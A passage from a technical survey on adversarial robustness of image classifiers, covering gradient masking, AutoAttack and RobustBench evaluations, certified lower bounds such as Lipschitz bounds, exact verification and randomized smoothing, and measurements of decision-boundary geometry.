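| Transforming the input, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the input towards more probable images, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

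Defense-GAN, the defence that partly withstood the attacks, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and the new attacks did not reduce their robustness below what their developers had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking that an evaluator can check. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole picture. A larger budget should produce more errors. Many small steps should work better than one large one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient search has found none. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed one of these checks in its developers' own results. Perturbations made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct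 attack left it at 80%. Passing every check does not rule out masking, because the list may not cover every kind.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no such tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

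Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and, at set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the difference between the logits of the true class and another class, divided by a second difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change the loss. FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

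Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits affects how many errors PGD finds. On one CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD found few errors. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which cannot change any prediction or distance to the decision boundary, the same attack found many more. The full AutoAttack reduced this network's robust accuracy to 40.22%, whereas AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD alone left it at 79.67%.

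Across 49 defended models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own model. It did much worse on other models, such as another CIFAR-10 defence on which cross-entropy PGD left an accuracy of 89.48% and the version with the rescaled loss left 0%.

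AutoAttack's four attacks together can find more errors than the best of them alone. Against one defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, but the combination reduced it to 18.50% because the attacks succeeded on different images. AutoAttack's result was close to exact in one unusual case, where it reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 93.96% for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and a certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%.

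RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the ranking covered more than 120 models and gave both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each. The best known accuracy is included because other attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack missed, in which case the lower figure is the better estimate.

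### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In the most systematic recent check on AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. They tuned the combination on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets the two methods nearly agreed, with AutoAttack giving robust accuracies 0.2 points lower on average. In ℓ2 the new combination gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. The largest drop was for an ImageNet model at a budget of 3, from 20.3% to 15.5%. The distance was therefore at most 3 for at least 48 of the 1,000 test images on which AutoAttack had found no adversarial perturbation within that budget. The agreement in ℓ∞ is reassuring but limited evidence, since every attack in the new combination follows gradients and gradient masking could make them all miss shorter perturbations.

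Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving computation by rejecting a new defence if a short attack on it already gives lower robust accuracy at every budget than a long attack on an established one. Further searching can only lower the new defence's figures. This is a reasonable screening rule, but it does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because its figures are also upper bounds that a better attack might lower.

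Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes several newer cases of masking. One involves diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up the input before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests of this defence had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws, and that its robustness collapsed once they corrected both. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under some training settings. Talluri also reports an attack that beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for cases where the gradient of one part of the loss overwhelms that of the other.

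Testing with a single attack can mislead even when the model has no defence. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) tested a detector that separates real photographs from generated ones and labels 99.89% of unmodified images correctly. PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack each reduced its accuracy to 0%, but FAB alone reduced it only to 16.85%.

Large pretrained image encoders, which developers reuse for many tasks, are also vulnerable at standard budgets. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) built a defended system on such encoders to spot faulty products in photographs. The system's score is the chance that it ranks a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one, so guessing gives 50%. On one standard collection, the score fell from 97.7% to 76.2% under PGD at 8/255, and to 67.1% under an attack adapted to every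 part of the defence. On a second collection, the score was 61.8% under ordinary PGD and 62.5% under the adapted attack, so knowing more about a defence does not always make an attack stronger.

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for commercial models that accept both images and text, so Zhang and colleagues relied on perturbations transferring from public models. Each successful attack shows that the nearest error is no farther from the original image than the altered image is. A failed attack may mean only that the perturbation did not transfer.

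## Certificates: proven lower bounds on the distance

Certificates prove lower bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, which attacks cannot do. Useful bounds are hard to get because a proof that greatly overestimates how much a perturbation can change the classifier's output is still valid but certifies only a tiny radius.

An invented network with a single input x illustrates several of the methods. The difference between the scores of its two classes is

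g(x) = 2 − 10x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.1)

At the input x = 0, the logit margin is 2. As x increases, the margin falls by 10 per unit until x = 0.1, where the ReLU switches on and slows the fall to 1 per unit. It reaches zero at x = 1.1. The margin only rises as x decreases from 0, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.1.

### Margins and Lipschitz constants

If the score difference between the predicted class and every rival has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a perturbation of length r can reduce the logit margin m by at most Lr. The label cannot change before the margin reaches zero, so

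distance ≥ m/L

The invented network has m = 2 and a steepest slope of 10, which certifies a radius of 0.2. This is less than a fifth of the true distance, because the bound is calculated as if the slope were 10 all the way to the boundary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved the bound for ReLU networks and for all the usual norms. They calculate a radius for each rival class, using a separate slope constant for each, and take the smallest. The constant can also be local, meaning it holds only within some radius R of the input, but then the certified radius cannot exceed R.

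A large margin gives no lower bound on the distance without a bound on L. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a margin of 10.2 on one image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Any valid L for this network is therefore at least 146.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant in ℓ2 is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this method to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it on AlexNet to explain how small changes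 to a picture could grow into large changes in the output.

The product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers of norm 2 give L = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a margin of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.002, which is half a brightness step in a single colour value. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Virmaux and Scaman show that the product can overestimate the true constant by a further factor at every activation layer, such as a layer of ReLUs.

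*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of 2,510 for AlexNet and about 10¹³ for GoogLeNet, while the largest ratios of output change to input change among sampled images were 0.007 and 0.05. Sampling can miss steeper places, so the true constants lie between these figures, a range of 14 orders of magnitude for GoogLeNet. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) obtained tighter bounds by considering only the neighbourhood of one image and tracking which units output zero there. This gave the largest certified distances known at the time for AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image network.

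### Exact distances in small networks

Each linear piece of a ReLU network corresponds to one on/off pattern of its units, and thirty undecided units allow more than a billion patterns. All known exact verification methods take exponential time in the worst case, although solvers are often much faster in practice.

One approach is mixed-integer programming, which Tjeng and colleagues used for their exact error rates. Suppose a unit's input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0. The program describes its output y with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

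y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver then searches for a perturbation within the budget that raises another class's score to at least that of the original class. It either finds one or proves that none exists, and repeating the search with different budgets narrows down the distance.

Other methods use the geometry of the linear pieces. Singla and Feizi start with the polyhedron that contains the input. If the nearest decision boundary lies inside it, the linear formula gives a lower bound on the distance. Otherwise, any perturbation that changes the class has to leave the polyhedron, so it is at least as long as the distance to the nearest face. The smaller of these two numbers is a certificate. In the invented network, the linear formula gives 0.2 but the nearest face is 0.1 away, so the certificate is 0.1. This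 certificate is very fast to compute, but it can never exceed the distance to the nearest face.

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, continues into the neighbouring pieces:

1. List the faces of the input's polyhedron and their distances from the input.
2. Take the nearest face on the list.
3. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the exact answer.
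4. Otherwise, add the faces of the polyhedron on the other side and return to step 2.

No part of the decision boundary can be nearer than the face taken in step 2, so the certified region grows until it meets the boundary. A search that runs out of time still gives a valid lower bound. In the invented network, GeoCert passes the face at distance 0.1 and stops at 1.1, the true distance to the boundary.

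Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming and with Fast-Lip, a quick method based on local Lipschitz constants. They used 128 images and a network with 70 hidden units that tells the digit 1 from the digit 7:

| Method | Average ℓ∞ distance | Average ℓ2 distance | Time per image in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 0.136 | 1.289 | 0.01 s |
| GeoCert | 0.191 | 1.555 | 4.8 s |
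| Mixed-integer programming | 0.191 | 1.555 | 4.0 s |

The two exact methods agree, and the fast certificate is 29% too low in ℓ∞ and 17% too low in ℓ2. On another small network, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had certified a radius of 2.25 for one image, compared with 2.0 for mixed-integer programming and 1.78 for Fast-Lip.

### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

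Verifiers for larger networks begin with an approximation that errs on the safe side. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. For an input z between l and u, with slope k = u/(u − l),

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ kz − kl

Their algorithm propagates these lines through the network. The bounds on one layer supply l and u for the next, and the last step gives a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

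At a budget of 0.5, the ReLU in the invented network has an input between −0.6 and 0.4, so k = 0.4. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives a margin of at least 1.64 − 6.4x, which is −1.56 at x = 0.5. Because this bound is negative, the relaxation can't prove that the class stays the same within the budget, even though the true margin at x = 0.5 is 0.6. Interval arithmetic, which bounds every term separately, gives a looser lower bound of −3.

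Branch and bound handles such failures by splitting the problem into cases. If the ReLU is off, x is at most 0.1 and the margin is 2 − 10x, which is at least 1. If it is on, the margin is 1.1 − x, which is at least 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network has a certified radius of 0.5. A lower line of slope 1 would have proved this without splitting, but in a deep network some error usually remains whichever lines the verifier chooses. With many units, the verifier splits them one at a time, drops every case whose bound is positive and continues with the rest. If it finishes, the answer is exact, but the number of cases can double with each split.

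Liu and colleagues found that interval arithmetic sometimes gives tighter bounds than the parallel lines, mostly in networks with few layers or very narrow ones, so they keep the tighter bound for each unit. They also let the size of the allowed perturbation differ from pixel to pixel, which makes the certified region a box with unequal sides. This box has a larger volume than the best box with equal sides.

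The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues. Most verification studies test whether each image is safe at one fixed budget. Bosman and colleagues instead used α,β-CROWN and a related verifier to find each image's ℓ∞ distance. They tested several budgets in parallel and cancelled any test that a faster result had made unnecessary. This gives a proven lower bound, which falls short of the true distance by at least the spacing between the budgets, and by more if the verifier runs out of time or memory.

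For 11 of 12 small MNIST networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of images much farther from the boundary than most. The distances did not differ significantly between training and test images. An image far from one network's boundary was usually far from the others' too, although some images were much closer to one network's boundary than to another's. Complete verification of larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

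### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by turning it into a different classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate for it in 2019. The certified ℓ2 radius is

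σΦ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the top label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

To see why, suppose that noisy copies of x are labelled "cat" with probability p, and an attacker moves x by a distance r. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that, among all networks with this value of p, the one whose probability of "cat" falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x to give "cat" probability p. After the move, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r and the probability of "cat" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

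The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have an adversarial example at distance 0.01, because a small pocket of errors hardly affects the vote. The original network must also handle heavy noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

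The classifier can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is still only 1.90.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the certificates weaken as images get larger. A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only R/√d in ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 becomes 0.021, or about 5/255. For an ImageNet photograph, which usually enters a network as 150,528 values, the same radius becomes 0.003, less than one brightness step. Certifying 8/255 on such a photograph would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12. At p = 0.99, that requires noise with a standard deviation five times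 the range from black to white. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this conversion from ℓ2 as a way to reach state-of-the-art certified robustness in ℓ∞.

### Estimates that are not proofs

For large networks without smoothing, Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which uses an estimate of the Lipschitz constant rather than a proven bound. They sampled points around an image, measured the gradient of the score difference at each point and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the region. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate. It can be computed without running an attack, even for ImageNet networks, and the scores broadly agreed with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks found.

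Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the samples miss the steepest places, the estimated constant can be too low and the score too high. Goodfellow's counterexample is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER does not strictly apply to it, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz, and the samples will still almost never land on a ramp.

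*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses logits, which do not saturate as probabilities do, and that sampling many points makes it likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. It accepted that layers without a usable gradient needed separate treatment. Using logits and many samples makes some failures less likely, but the main objection remains that the user cannot tell from the score when the samples have missed a steep place. CLEVER therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance.

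In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) follow the gradient from the input in a straight line until it crosses the decision boundary at some distance t. As with any attack, t is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. They also proved that, for a smooth classifier and an input close enough to the boundary, the true distance is at least t/ρ, where ρ can be about 1.46. With that ρ and a t of 0.30, the true distance is between about 0.21 and 0.30.

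The theorem's guarantee holds only for images close enough to the decision boundary. How close they must be depends on how sharply the classifier curves, and nobody can easily compute this for a deep network. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues estimated it from data, so although the theorem is proven, applying it to these networks relies on an unproven estimate. On their CIFAR-10 network, the guarantee seemed to hold up to a distance of 0.13, but images were about 0.49 from the boundary on average, so it left out most of them. In rare cases on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of clothing images, an attack succeeded below the supposed lower bound.

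### Certified accuracy and the gap to attacks

The best deterministic certificates in ℓ2 come from networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it, so the product of the layer norms is 1 at any depth. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a margin of m certifies a radius of m/√2. For one such network, Brau, Piras and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.24 on a CIFAR-10 image. This corresponds to a margin of 0.34, a thirtieth of the margin that the ordinary network lost within a distance of 0.07.

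These certificates need only one run of the network, so they work at sizes far beyond the reach of exact verification. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained models with up to two billion parameters. The table gives their best results at most of the budgets they tested. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the certificate covers the budget:

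| Model | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| Same model | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger budget | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

Larger models did better on ImageNet, where earlier designs had stopped improving. The method does not yet extend to standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

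For the CIFAR-10 model at 108/255, true robust accuracy is at least 55.8% and cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 92.7%. Running a strong attack on the model would lower the upper bound, but the remaining gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both.

Exact distances can answer that question for small networks, and the answer varies. On the first of the digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, the attack came much closer to the true error rate than the earlier certificate did. But on a set of MNIST images, Jordan and colleagues found that exact ℓ2 distances were on average 31.6% shorter than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

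Errors in the program that computes a certificate can also make it wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in the original code of a well-known method, GloRo. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but there were more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. The power method, commonly used to compute a layer's spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, because stopping those early can only make the radius too small.

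## Measurements of the boundary around real images

An image can be very close to the decision boundary in one direction and far from it in almost every other. Boundary distance is only the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. Researchers have also measured the distance in other directions and how the boundary bends from one direction to the next.

### Random and worst-case directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance d from an image with n values. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and a step in any other direction approaches the boundary only by the step's component along that path. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages 1/n, and the component along the shortest path is typically about 1/√n. A random step therefore has to be about d√n long to reach the boundary. (Half of all random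 directions point away from the boundary, and the step then has to be taken in the opposite direction.) The factor √n is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result for an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. A unit vector along the shortest path to the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/n) onto such a subspace, so the distance to the boundary grows from d to about √(n/m) times d. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the shortest one, which may still be invisible.

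This formula fit real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the distance to the boundary averaged 10.4 to 11.0 times the unrestricted distance, close to the predicted factor of 10. They measured both distances with a search similar to DeepFool, so both are upper bounds and their ratio is an estimate. In another test, they built the subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding a faint combination of these words to a photograph changed its label without visibly changing the photograph.

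Curvature can change the factor greatly, because a random step moves almost entirely sideways and even a slight bend in the boundary adds up over that distance. Suppose the label changes outside a ball of radius 50d, and the image is inside it, at distance d from the surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways step leaves the ball after about 10d, however large n is. With a flat boundary, a random step from a CIFAR-10 image would have to be about 55d long. A random step may never reach a boundary that bends away from the image.

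The theorem covers only nearly flat boundaries, because it requires that a ball with a radius of at least 5n/m times d fit on each side of every boundary point without crossing the boundary. The minimum radius is 500d for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, and more than 15,000d for a single random direction on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this radius for real networks. They instead drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except where those of different classes met.

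### Error rates in noise

If random and worst-case distances are linked, errors in random noise should predict the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value. They assumed that noise does not change the true label. If the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, only the noise component at right angles to the boundary matters. That component has standard deviation σ whatever the number of pixels. It carries the image across the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so

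d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, the distance to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an ImageNet photograph. For the photograph, a 1% error rate therefore implies that the nearest error is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Making the network more accurate in noise moves the boundary little, and even an error rate of one in a million would put the nearest error only 0.48 away.

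The certified radius in randomized smoothing has the same form, but it is a guaranteed minimum distance for the smoothed classifier. The formula here gives the exact distance for an ordinary classifier if the error set is a half-space. Otherwise, its estimate can be too small or too large. Suppose a classifier misclassifies every point more than 5.7 away from a CIFAR-10 image and no point nearer. Noise with σ = 0.1 would again cause about 1% errors, but the nearest error would be 5.7 away, not 0.23 as the formula gives. If the error set instead included a thin spike that came very close to the image, the error rate would hardly change, and the formula would overestimate the distance.

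For most real images, the measured distance to the boundary was close to the formula's prediction. Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error up to a distance of 1. The adversarially trained model departed most from the formula, with larger distances than predicted. All the measured distances are upper bounds, so some images may be closer to the boundary than the formula implies.

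A photograph of a panda shows how this can happen. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at 0.19, reasonably close to the prediction. But an attack allowed to cause any error reached the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a much nearer boundary that the noise estimate had missed.

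The formula gives a proven upper bound on the median distance from the noisy copies to an error, whatever the shape of the error set. In the example with errors beyond 5.7, the original image is far from any error, but a typical noisy copy is at 5.5, within about 0.2 of one. Ford and colleagues found that five real models were close to this limit, so the median distance from their noisy images to an error could not increase much unless the models made fewer errors in noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a related bound for a simple artificial dataset.

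Noise tests need no gradients, so they also offer a check on gradient masking. Several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had discredited did no better in noise than an undefended network. However, the check can mislead, since an adversarially trained MNIST network that does resist small perturbations labelled only 78% of images correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Its behaviour is far from linear, apparently because it learned to turn each pixel black or white.

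### Many directions to a nearby boundary

Error rates in noise do not reveal how many separate directions lead to a nearby boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. For each image, they:

1. searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label and kept every pixel value valid
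2. searched for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to the first
3. continued in this way, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50
4. drew 100 random directions within the subspace that these perturbations span, and located the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving an interval.

They repeated the last step for subspaces of different sizes. The search found 50 directions for every image. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a label change within a given distance along the first and tenth directions, for two versions of one network:

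| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distance grew fastest over the first few directions. Perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

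Every label change in the table is real, so each distance is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary in that direction, and the boundary is close in many directions. A better search could only raise the counts for the first direction, but it could raise or lower those for the tenth, because the tenth direction depends on the nine found before it. The comparison between the two kinds of training is less certain, because the search may have worked less well on the adversarially trained network.

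Finding 50 directions at right angles to one another suggests that the boundaries are curved. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries around each image, one for each rival class, and all of them are flat. If every search found the exact shortest route to a boundary, then after at most nine searches, any direction at right angles to those already found would run parallel to all nine boundaries and never cross one. Inexact searches could also explain finding more than nine directions, because a search that misses part of a shortest route leaves that part available to later directions.

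The boundary was usually not much farther away between the 50 directions than along them, though in a few cases it was much farther. This is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. However, Paiton and colleagues counted a random direction only if it met the boundary at valid pixel values. As few as 40% of directions did so for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary was probably farther away in the excluded directions, so the averages may understate its distance.

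The training method affected the distance to the boundary more than the architecture did. After measuring a ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two networks had almost the same distances with ordinary training. The larger one had longer distances when both were trained adversarially, but this difference was small compared with the gap between the two kinds of training. The comparison covers only two related designs, with one training run for each combination of design and training method. On MNIST, five training runs gave similar results, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, and many of the MNIST boundaries lie outside the range of valid pixel values.

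### Curvature and volume

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, with ten directions each. They used networks with smooth units because a ReLU network's boundary bends only at the joins between its flat pieces. They called the curvature positive where the boundary bows towards the image and negative where it bows away. Every boundary point they examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. For ordinary networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative.

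The boundary bent more within the subspaces of adversarial directions than within random ones. This helps reconcile the 50 directions with the flatness Fawzi and colleagues reported, since their formula concerns random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and usually increased the number of different classes found near an image.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested the formulas on a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is 0.1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150,000 on average, but the printed version leaves out a rescaling of the gradient. A 2016 formula by Poole and others includes the rescaling and was off by only 0.01, exactly the error caused by adding one zero to nine correct values. Whether the older measurements are wrong therefore depends on the code used to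 make them, and Paiton and colleagues accept that those measurements may have been correct in their own settings.

Another measurement is how much of the boundary lies near the data. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated this with Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula, which states that for a small ε, the points within ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. They drew 100,000 random points near training images and counted how many the fast gradient sign method could push across the boundary by changing each value by no more than a set limit, which was between 0.002 and 0.003 depending on the network and the images. A higher share of points crossing means there is more boundary in the region.

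They applied this to small networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images had the least boundary near the training images when the dropout rate was at or just below the one that gave the best test accuracy. The pattern was less consistent for fully connected networks, which are less suited to images.

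The method counts a point as far from the boundary whenever the attack fails, so apart from sampling error it can only underestimate the volume. Burfitt and colleagues noticed that gradients often vanished at points far from the data, which made the attack much less effective there. If dropout also changes how often the attack fails, that may account for some of the apparent change in volume.

### Universal perturbations

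The boundaries around different images also have directions in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, constructed a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. They added the current perturbation to each of 10,000 training photographs in turn. Whenever the label didn't change, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter it, added this to the perturbation and projected the result back to within the allowed size.

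The perturbations, limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10/255, changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they were made for. They also transferred between networks, and one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five. These figures count changed predictions rather than errors. All six networks date from 2016 or earlier.

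A universal perturbation gives only a loose upper bound on the distance for each image. In the ℓ2 version, its length was about 4% of an average image's length. DeepFool's perturbations for individual images averaged 0.19% on GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, so the universal one was about 20 times as long. That is still much shorter than a perturbation in a random direction, which would have to be about 388 times as long as DeepFool's if the boundary were flat. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one perturbation per class directly from a network's weights, without any training images. These perturbations fooled ImageNet networks 34% to 51% of the time.

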